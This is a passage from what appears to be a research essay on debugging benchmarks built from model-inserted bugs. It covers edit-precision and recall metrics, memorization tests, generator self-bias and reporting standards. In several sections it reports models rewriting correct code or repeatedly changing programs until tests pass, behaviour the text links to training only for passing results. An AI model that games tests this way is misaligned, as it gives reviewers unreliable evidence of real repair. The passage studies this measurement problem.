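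A solver that has seen the correct program in training can pass the tests without looking at the bug, even if the bug is new. The age of the task and of the correct program matters more. The single-line set of *Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes its programs from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, which are both public. The LeetCode solutions that Tian and colleagues used were newer than GPT-4's training data, but the problems could be older and have other published solutions. Even the newest solutions they used are years old for a solver trained in 2026.

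Regeneration can be easier when the prompt describes the task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives the solver the task description along with the buggy code. Tian and colleagues' standard prompt contains only the buggy code, so the solver has to infer the task, although a method name such as `twoSum` would identify a LeetCode problem.

### Edit precision and bug recall

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* checks the solver's edits one bug at a time to separate targeted repairs from rewrites. For each bug, the software finds the solver's edits in that part of the program, combines them with the reference fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the solver has fixed that bug, even if its complete repair fails because of a mistake elsewhere.

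Suppose a program has k bugs and the solver edits N lines in total. Let eᵢ be the number of lines in the reference fix for bug i, and let Fᵢ be 1 if the solver fixed that bug and 0 if it did not. Then:

edit precision = (F₁e₁ + F₂e₂ + … + F_k e_k) / N

bug recall = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_k) / k

For example, a generator might put two bugs in the binary search program by changing `low < high` to `low <= high` and the final `return -1` to `return 0`. Each reference fix changes one line. A solver returns this version, in which it has edited five lines:

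```python
def find(values, target):
    low, high = 0, len(values)
    while low < high:                       # edited, fixes a bug
        middle = low + (high - low) // 2    # edited
        if target == values[middle]:        # edited
            return middle
        elif values[middle] < target:       # edited
            low = middle + 1
        elif values[middle] > target:       # edited
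            high = middle
    return 0
```

The first edit repairs the loop, and the other four reword correct lines without changing what they do. A program that combines the solver's loop with the reference line `return -1` passes all the tests, so F₁ is 1. The solver did not fix the second bug, so F₂ is 0. Its precision is 1/5 (20%), and its recall is 1/2 (50%). The solver's complete program still returns 0 for missing values, so it fails the tests and does not count toward the pass rate.

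If the solver had also restored `return -1`, it would have passed, with 100% recall and a precision of 2/6, or 33%. A solver that changed only the two faulty lines would have scored 100% on both measures, but the two repairs would count equally toward the pass rate.

A sensible fix can be slightly longer than the reference fix. The benchmark therefore allows up to two extra lines per bug in the single-line set, and one in the multi-line set, if no shorter part of the solver's edit passes the tests. This allowance doesn't affect the example, because restoring the loop condition is enough to pass the tests.

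Precision also falls when a solver tries to fix a bug and fails, since those edits earn no credit. Low precision can therefore result from wrong edits as well as unnecessary ones.

### Similar pass rates, different repairs

The nine solvers on the single-line set differ far more in precision than in pass rate:

| Solver | Edit precision | Bug recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
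| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 56.6% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 54.6% | 66.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 51.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex have almost the same pass rate, but their precision differs by 32 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has the highest pass rate and the second-lowest precision. Before the builders removed the easiest items, precision was 78.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

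The last three solvers in the table have lower recall than pass rates. A program that passes every test should have no bugs left, so the software must be failing to count some passing repairs as fixes. The builders inspected repairs by hand and found that this usually happens because the solver restructured the code. The gap is larger on the transfer test's 40 single-bug DebugBench items. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 90.0% of them with a recall of 74.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 87% on both measures.

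Newer models show the same difference on the multi-line set. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed fewer items but had a precision of about 78%, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 inserted nearly half of the bugs itself, so this comparison alone can't show whether its edits are more precise in general.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) provide a check that doesn't rely on a language model to insert bugs. They used fixed rules, such as swapping `<` and `<=`, to put one or two bugs into 400 short functions from BigCodeBench. For each passing repair, they divided the number of tokens the solver changed by the length of the longer version, then subtracted the same figure for the reference fix. This *excess edit distance* was 0.30 for GPT-5.5 and 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.7.

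Claude Opus 4.7 also passed more often on these functions, at 91.8% compared with 80.8%. Which of the two models passes more often therefore depends on the benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.7 made more targeted edits on both, so a high pass rate evidently does not require large edits.

Most large edits keep some of the original code. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the correct fix changes a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check and convert the input. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a manual inspection of repairs that fixed every bug but made extra edits. About two thirds fixed the bug and also altered correct code nearby, while only 7.8% were new solutions written from scratch.

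Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 8,195 passing repairs by five frontier models, including its own. It labeled 63.2% of the 530 largest edits as solving the task again instead of patching the code. Such rewrites were much rarer among smaller edits. Weighting the published shares by the number of repairs in each size group gives about 14% of all passing repairs.

### The effect of instructions and feedback

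The solvers in the table above had instructions to fix only the bugs, keep their edits minimal and not write a new solution. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also reports results without these instructions for a sample of 500 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%, and no solver's precision reached 60%. Gemini's high precision in the main results therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

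Zhu and colleagues tested the reverse change by adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 model configurations, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5's excess edit distance fell by almost half, and its pass rate rose by nearly three percentage points.

If solvers had to rewrite programs to pass, this request should have lowered their pass rates. The small increase suggests that solvers rewrite mostly by default and could have fixed the same bugs with smaller edits. But they still changed more than necessary, so they may have kept rewriting the programs they couldn't otherwise repair.

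*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) attributes the habit to repair methods that optimize only for correct results. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model, one with a reward for passing the tests and the other with an added penalty for unnecessary edits. The penalty reduced the excess edit distance from 0.189 to 0.050, and the pass rate was higher (78.2% versus 73.5%). On real Java bugs from Defects4J, the penalty also made the repairs smaller and left the pass rate nearly unchanged, although these small models repaired at most 15% of the bugs.

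Letting the solver try again does not make its edits more precise. In one test on 500 programs, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* allowed solvers up to three revisions after a failure. In another, it also gave them the tests and the error messages. Pass rates and recall rose in both, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower with the error messages than without them. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a precision of only about 50%. A solver with several attempts can keep changing more of the program until it passes.

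### Testing for memorized solutions

A solver that has memorized the reference program can look like an excellent debugger. For example, if a benchmark inserts a bug into a published binary search, a solver that reproduces the published code exactly will change only the faulty line. Its precision and recall will both be 100%, so neither measure can detect the memorization.

Rewriting the reference program before inserting the bug can reveal whether a solver is reproducing the published version instead of debugging. Suppose the benchmark's version uses `left` and `right` where the published one has `low` and `high`. A solver that reproduces the published version would change many correct lines, so its precision should drop sharply.

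*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests this by rewriting the programs. Rewriting had little effect on the pass rate, as described earlier. Precision rose from 73.0% on the original programs to 76.5% when the same model rewrote the code and inserted the bug, and to 75.8% when different models did the two steps. Recall rose from 83.1% to about 87% in both cases. If the solvers had often reproduced the published code word for word, precision would have fallen.

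The builders conclude that memorization has at most a minor influence on how solvers edit. This is reasonable for word-for-word copying, but the experiment can't show how much memory contributes to the pass rate. Rewriting the code doesn't change the task or its tests, so a solver that remembers any correct solution can still submit it and pass. A solver might also remember how the algorithm works and use that to find the wrong line, in which case its edits would still be precise. To detect these effects, a builder would have to change the task so that the remembered solution is wrong, or use tasks newer than the solver's training data.

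The multi-line set doesn't solve the problem either. Its builders had Claude Opus 4.7 make new bugs, partly because newer solvers might have trained on the original programs. But the new bugs are in code from popular public projects, which the solvers may also have seen in training.

### Repairing programs that a model can't write

In an early comparison of debugging and writing code, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solve from scratch the same LeetCode problems whose solutions they had to debug. For both models, fixing syntax and reference errors was easier than writing a solution. Fixing logic errors or programs with several bugs was about as hard as writing the code, or harder.

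They also used the *phi coefficient* to measure whether a model succeeded at both tasks on the same problems. The coefficient is 0 if success at one task is unrelated to success at the other, and 1 if the model always either succeeds at both or fails at both. For GPT-4, it ranged from 0.12 for reference errors to 0.35 for logic errors.

A phi coefficient of 0.35 is too low for regeneration to explain most of the repairs. GPT-4 repaired about 70% of the single logic bugs. If it also solved 70% of those problems from scratch, a coefficient of 0.35 would mean that it repaired about 81% of the bugs in problems it could solve and 45% in problems it couldn't. Some of the repairs in the second group could be luck, since a model may fail to solve a problem once and succeed on the next attempt, but GPT-4 probably used the buggy code to make many of them.

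The positive coefficients do not prove that the remaining repairs were rewrites, because a difficult problem makes both tasks harder. GPT-4 also had no task description when debugging, which made regenerating the code less convenient than in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

### Whether a correct rewrite is a legitimate repair

Someone who only wants a working program may not care how the solver produced it. Starting over can even be the better strategy. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) has models regenerate contest programs that are still wrong after repairs, to get a coherent solution instead of patches for isolated defects. In the example it gives, the new program passed every test.

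This argument is strongest when a program's whole approach is wrong, as with some unintended bugs. In a program with injected bugs, everything outside the injected lines comes from a working program, so there is rarely a reason to replace it.

A larger edit also takes more work to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess edit distance. *PAFT* (2026), which trains models to make smaller repairs, found that a measure of edit distance matched reviewers' judgments better than simpler measures of patch size.

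Unnecessary edits can also add mistakes that the tests don't catch. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a real bug in a program that decodes position messages. The correct fix adds one check that enough data remains. A language model added six checks, one of which makes the program skip the time field in some incomplete messages and then read part of that field as status data. The repair passed the tests because none of them used such a message.

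Other mistakes do make the tests fail. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examines a set of failed repairs that each contained some correct edits. Of these, 39.2% fixed every injected bug but introduced a new one. They would have passed if they had left the rest of the program unchanged.

A correct rewrite therefore counts as a repair, but it is weak evidence of debugging skill. The functions that Zhu and colleagues used have about ten lines of code on average, so a solver can easily replace the whole function. In a project with thousands of files, the solver has to find the fault first, and a high pass rate on short exercises doesn't show that it can do that.

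### Weaknesses of the metrics

Precision and recall depend on a single reference fix for each bug, so a solver can lose credit for a different fix that is just as small. This happens in about 3% of passing repairs. A more common problem is that the software tests the edits for each bug separately, even if they work only together.

Suppose a solver corrects the loop condition `low <= high` and also renames `low` and `high` to `left` and `right` throughout the function. The complete program passes. But when the software tests only the edits around the loop condition, the later lines still update `low` and `high`, so the loop may never end, and the solver gets zero for both precision and recall. The low precision is fair because the renaming was unnecessary, but the recall is wrong because the solver fixed the bug. In the manual inspection, about 12% of passing repairs lost recall because of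 extra edits or restructuring.

The metrics can also score rewrites too highly. If no small part of a rewrite passes the tests on its own, the solver still gets credit for the maximum number of lines, which is three for each single-line bug. A solver that replaces all 20 lines of a program would have a precision of 15% if the program had one such bug and 60% if it had four. Precision is therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of bugs per program.

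Measures based only on edit size avoid the matching problem but have others. *QiMeng-PRepair* uses the share of lines that a solver modified but acknowledges that this share doesn't reflect perceived precision equally well in short and long programs. One annotator checked 100 large passing edits for Zhu and colleagues and found that 17 were valid alternative fixes.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between its scores and experts' judgments, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the repairs. That is good enough to detect large differences between solvers, such as the 32-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex, but a difference of a few points could come from the way the software matches edits to bugs.

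## Design choices that reduce dependence on the generator

No single measure removes every influence a generator can have on the scores. Builders can leave generators out of the ranking, mix several of them, rewrite their output, train a special generator, or compare the resulting bugs with natural ones. Each choice has a drawback, usually higher expense, lower precision or fewer models left to rank.

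### Keeping the generator out of the ranking

If none of the ranked solvers wrote any of the bugs, none can gain an advantage from being tested on its own. *BloomAPR* (2025), a framework for testing automated repair, therefore uses a separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write its synthetic bugs. This is meant to avoid both favoring a solver that shares the generator's style and the "homework problem", in which a model is tested on work that it or a closely related model helped to write.

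The drawback is that the strongest models make good generators and are also the ones readers most want to see ranked. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* ranks eight models on its multi-line set, and four of them are also in its pool of generators. Two of the other four, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from the same companies as generators. Excluding every model that shares a company with a generator would leave only Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.6.

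Using older models as generators makes it easier to exclude them from testing. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write code-completion tasks, then tested only newer models. But these included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which come from the same families as the generators, so tendencies that persist within a family could still affect the scores.

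Excluding the generator from the evaluation is least limiting when the solvers are much weaker than the generator. Xu and colleagues had three frontier models each build a benchmark in Bemba for three open models, and all three benchmarks ranked the open models in the same order. But bias remained substantial when the frontier models ranked each other.

A builder could also keep the generators in the ranking but score each one only on other models' bugs. This rule favors generators that make harder bugs, because their own bugs don't count toward their scores. In the single-line set of *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex made the easiest bugs, and an average solver repairs 69.4% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the hardest, and an average solver repairs 74.8% of the rest. The rule alone would give Claude an advantage of more than five points over GPT-5.1-Codex. A fair comparison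 of these two models would use only the 1,937 bugs from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues never gave a solver a bug report it had written, but a solver could still be tested on bugs it had inserted. The advantage of about 12 points for LM Modify appeared under this rule.

### Using several generators

When several models insert the bugs, each is tested on its own bugs in only part of the benchmark. How much this helps depends on the mix of generators.

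Suppose solvers A, B and D are equally skilled. A and B each made some of the bugs and do 12 points better on their own, and a third generator, C, made the rest. B's bugs are six points harder than the others. D made no bugs. The last three columns show the pooled pass rates if the generators contribute equally, or if A or B contributes half of the bugs and the other two a quarter each:

| Solver | A's bugs | B's bugs | C's bugs | Equal shares | Half from A | Half from B |
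|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 64% | 70% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| B | 70% | 76% | 70% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| D | 70% | 64% | 70% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 67.0% |

Changing the mix of bugs can put either A or B three points ahead. Equal shares make A and B tie, but D still trails them by four points because none of the bugs in the pool are its own. Adding generators shrinks this gap. If ten generators contributed equally, one with a 12-point advantage on its own bugs would gain only 1.2 points overall.

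The separate columns show that all three solvers score 70% on C's bugs, which readers can't see from the pooled scores. Publishing the columns takes almost no extra work, because the builder already has the results. Each column is based on fewer bugs than the pooled score, but with about 1,900 bugs per generator, as in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the standard error of a pass rate is only about one percentage point.

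Some builders instead report how closely scores agree across items from different generators. *UniCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, compared six models on problems by o4-mini and on 104 new ones by DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.984, and the paper concludes that the results don't support a significant self-preference.

The correlation can be this high even when one model has a large advantage, if the models differ widely in skill. Suppose six models score 20, 35, 50, 60, 70 and 80% on one set. On the other set, the fourth model scores 10 points higher because it made the items, and the others score the same. The correlation between the two sets of scores is still 0.985.

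Kumarappan and colleagues tested for favoritism more directly. They fitted a statistical model to all the pass and fail results, with terms for the solver, the generator's family, the programming language, the task category and the completion length. They added a term for whether the solver and generator belonged to the same family, and its effect was small and not statistically significant. The benchmark also has almost equal numbers of tasks from its three generators (597, 601 and 602), so none is overrepresented. Because the benchmark uses completion tasks, the result may not hold for bugs.

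### Having another model rewrite the material

A second model can paraphrase the generator's text to remove its characteristic style. Yuan and colleagues tested this as part of SILENCER, a method that combines several remedies. The table gives the resulting self-bias, where zero means that a model has no advantage on its own benchmark:

| Remedy | Maths | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
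|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Generators paraphrase each other's questions | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Generators combine their lists of topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Generators correct their answers after seeing other models' answers | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with a plain pool | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with a weighted pool | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

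Paraphrasing alone helped little, and pooling produced most of the improvement. The full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 across these tasks and a second way of generating questions. The correlation between model scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full method used about 30% more tokens.

Using more generators also reduced self-bias in a plain pool, from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. This drop may overstate the benefit to solvers outside the pool, like D in the example, because self-bias compares a model with an average that can include other generators, whose scores may also be too high.

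In the weighted pool, each generator's set starts with equal weight. The models' scores on each set are compared with their scores on the whole pool, and sets that agree more with the pool get more weight. This repeats until the weights settle. With three generators, weighting reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. If most of the generators shared a bias, weighting could make it worse, because the set without that bias would agree least with the pool and get the least weight.

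Yuan and colleagues didn't test code, and only some of these remedies carry over to debugging benchmarks. Correcting answers matters less when tests decide what is correct. Combining topic lists is similar to giving every generator the same list of bug types. Paraphrasing works for bug reports, but rewriting a buggy program is riskier because the second model might fix the bug or add another. A builder can avoid this by rewriting the reference program before inserting the bug and running the tests again. When *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tried this, the average pass rate hardly changed.

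Xu and colleagues suggest paraphrasing as future work but warn that it could introduce the rewriter's biases. If one model rewrites everything, its style replaces the generators' styles, and that model may gain the advantage the generators had.

Their selection of varied texts, which reduced Gemini's bias, also moved GPT-4.1's from −0.240 to −0.195, where zero means no bias, and Claude Opus 4's from −0.053 to 0.045. It required generating four times as many texts as the benchmark used. Generating four times as many bugs would be affordable for simple bug injection, which costs less than three cents per bug at the LM Modify prices given earlier. But a filter that favors unusual bugs could make the selected set less representative.

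### Training a generator outside the tested families

A bug generator trained on human fixes depends less on the habits that a prompted model brings to bug injection. It should also give no solver a family advantage, provided that none of the solvers belongs to its model family. Such a generator can be small, so a benchmark builder doesn't have to exclude a leading model from the evaluation.

A clean separation between solvers and generators has to cover every model in the pipeline, including the base model, any teacher model, the model that carries out the edits and the model that writes the bug reports. SWE-at-Scale lacked this separation because the Qwen and DeepSeek families included both solvers and models that helped to make the bugs.

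*RXSynth* (2026), a collection of Java bugs that cause runtime errors, comes closer to this standard, although its generator was the general model Claude Opus 4.7. One check used GPT-5.5, which is unrelated to both the generator and the model that validated the bugs. Shown a correct and a faulty version of a method, GPT-5.5 identified the faulty one in 96.7% of 210 synthetic pairs and 98.2% of 170 real ones. The synthetic bugs were therefore easy to recognize even for an unrelated model, but scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect an advantage for Claude.

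Training the generator requires thousands of suitable bug fixes, and the generator will reproduce whatever is unusual about the projects those fixes came from.

### Comparing with natural bugs

Even if no model has an advantage on bugs it inserted, a benchmark's ranking of solvers may not hold for natural bugs. To check, the builder can run the same solvers on an *anchor set*, a smaller collection of natural bugs, and report whether the rankings agree.

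Chen and colleagues' results show why this is useful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came third of four solvers on both human-made collections, SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, but first on all three LM Modify sets. It had made only one of those sets, so an advantage on its own bugs can't fully explain its lead. LM Modify's bugs seem to suit DeepSeek whichever model makes them, and comparing the generators with each other would not have revealed this.

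Different models also lead on the two human-made collections, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Verified and GLM-5.3-Flash on DeepSWE. Shibaev and colleagues point out that 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django. In their study, models trained specifically for SWE-bench generally didn't improve on other coding tasks, even within Django. Agreement between a generated benchmark and one human-made collection therefore supports only a claim about bugs similar to those in that collection.

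Natural bugs also tend to be public, so solvers may have seen the fixes. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines this problem, and its filter leaves only 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One leading system's pass rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7% on the remaining tasks. Using fewer tasks also raises the standard error from about 1.8 points to 3.3, so a test could easily miss a model's five-point advantage on its own bugs.

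Comparisons are easier to interpret when the real and synthetic bugs are in the same programs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether language models notice bugs in chip design code, used the same 42 designs for both. Its real bugs came from code that language models had written, and its synthetic ones were single rule-based changes. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 synthetic ones.

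In the same study, faulty checks in the tests made bugs from one trained generator look like a blind spot for the solvers. Most models were scored as missing 30% to 50% of these bugs before an audit of the tests revealed the problem. A builder who finds a large effect for one generator should check that generator's items before attributing the effect to the solvers.

Mixing real and synthetic bugs in one score would hide the differences between them. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of automated code review, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real samples counted. Part of the drop may be due to the size of the code changes, because the models also did much worse on large ones. The paper recommends that future evaluations include real code changes, or at least report real and synthetic results separately.

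### When solvers overtake the generator

As solvers improve, a benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between them, and DebugBench seems to be nearing the point where it no longer can. GPT-4 repaired about four fifths of its single-bug items, and GPT-5.1-Codex later repaired 36 of a sample of 40. With so few items, the latter's true rate could be from about 77% to 96%, and no newer frontier model seems to have a published result on the full benchmark. Some of DebugBench's items are also flawed, so differences between solvers that score above 90% may be a poor measure of skill.

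Some kinds of circularity decrease as a benchmark ages. People stop including the model that generated the bugs in serious comparisons, although its successors may share its habits. High scores also leave less room for a model to gain an advantage from being tested on bugs it wrote.

As the benchmark ages, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reruns its pipeline with newer generators, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7 for part of the multi-line set. The paper presents this as a way to keep up with new models, but scores on each renewed version are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On the multi-line set, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%, a gain of almost 16 points. The gain would appear to be only 8 points if GPT-5.5's multi-line score were compared with the 76.1% that GPT-5.1-Codex scored on the single-line set.

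Builders can link scores across versions of a benchmark by running some old solvers on each new version. Otherwise, readers may compare scores from different tests. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a programming language used in business software, has results from several versions and warns against treating them as a definitive ranking. On one fixed version, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points.

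Renewing the benchmark also brings back the original conflict, because the newest generator is usually one of the strongest models being ranked. Claude Opus 4.7 made nearly half of the multi-line items and ranked third among the eight solvers. If several models inserted bugs in the same projects, its advantage on its own bugs could be measured. Waiting a year and then ranking the generators' successors would not help much, because the successors would still be closely related to the generators.

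A newer generator doesn't guarantee harder items either. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a draft benchmark of 50 tasks, including bug fixes, and every model it could test received full credit on 42 of them. After about ten hours of revision, the benchmark ordered 80% of the pairs of those models correctly. Some of the revisions corrected wrong reference answers. Revising tasks until known models rank correctly is also a form of selection, so the builder needs to check the result on models that weren't used in the revision.

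Putting more bugs in each program also makes a benchmark harder. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent insert from 1 to about 50 bugs in each of 22 machine-learning projects. The best solve rate fell from 95% at the easiest level to 9% at the hardest. This method lets a generator keep producing hard benchmarks as solvers improve, but the individual bugs need not be any harder. If a solver had an independent 95% chance of repairing each bug, it would repair all 50 in about 8% of projects (0.95⁵⁰).

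The same arithmetic magnifies any advantage a model has in repairing bugs it inserted itself. If a model repairs 97% of its own bugs and an equally skilled rival repairs 95% of them, their solve rates differ by two percentage points when each project has one bug. With 50 bugs per project, their solve rates would be about 22% and 8%.

Wu and colleagues also offer a way to estimate difficulty without using solvers to filter the bugs. Their Code Complexity Index, which combines project size, dependencies between files and the size of the required fix, explained 95% of the variation in average solve rates across eight public benchmarks. A benchmark builder could use such an index to select harder bugs without penalizing the models that would otherwise serve as filters. But eight benchmarks are few for fitting a formula with four parameters, and an index that predicts averages may not predict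 how hard a single bug is.

### What a benchmark paper should report

Published papers already contain parts of what readers need to judge circularity. Kumarappan and colleagues give the number of items from each generator, Chen and colleagues give each solver's score on each generator's bugs, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives results before and after filtering. A paper should report at least the following together:

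- **Every model's role.** This means the exact version of each model that inserted bugs, wrote reports or tests, rewrote code, assigned labels, filtered items or judged results. For a trained generator, it includes the base model and any teacher. The ranking should mark solvers that had one of these roles or belong to the same family as a model that did.
- **The number of bugs from each generator**, before and after each filter.
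- **Each solver's pass rate on each generator's bugs**, with the number of items and a margin of error. At least one solver should be unrelated to any generator. Averages over solvers are not enough.
- **The effect of filtering by difficulty**, including the score of a solver whose results did not influence the selection.
- **Results on a named set of naturally occurring bugs**, separate from the synthetic results, with an account of which fixes the solvers may have seen.
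- **The share of flawed items** in a hand-checked sample, for each generator.
- **The benchmark version**, with scores for some of the same solvers on the previous version.

Builders already have most of these details in their records. The main extra work is the anchor set, the hand checks and a few more solver runs. A builder who can't do that work can still publish every solver's result on every item, along with the name of the generator that made the item, so that others can calculate the own-bug advantages.
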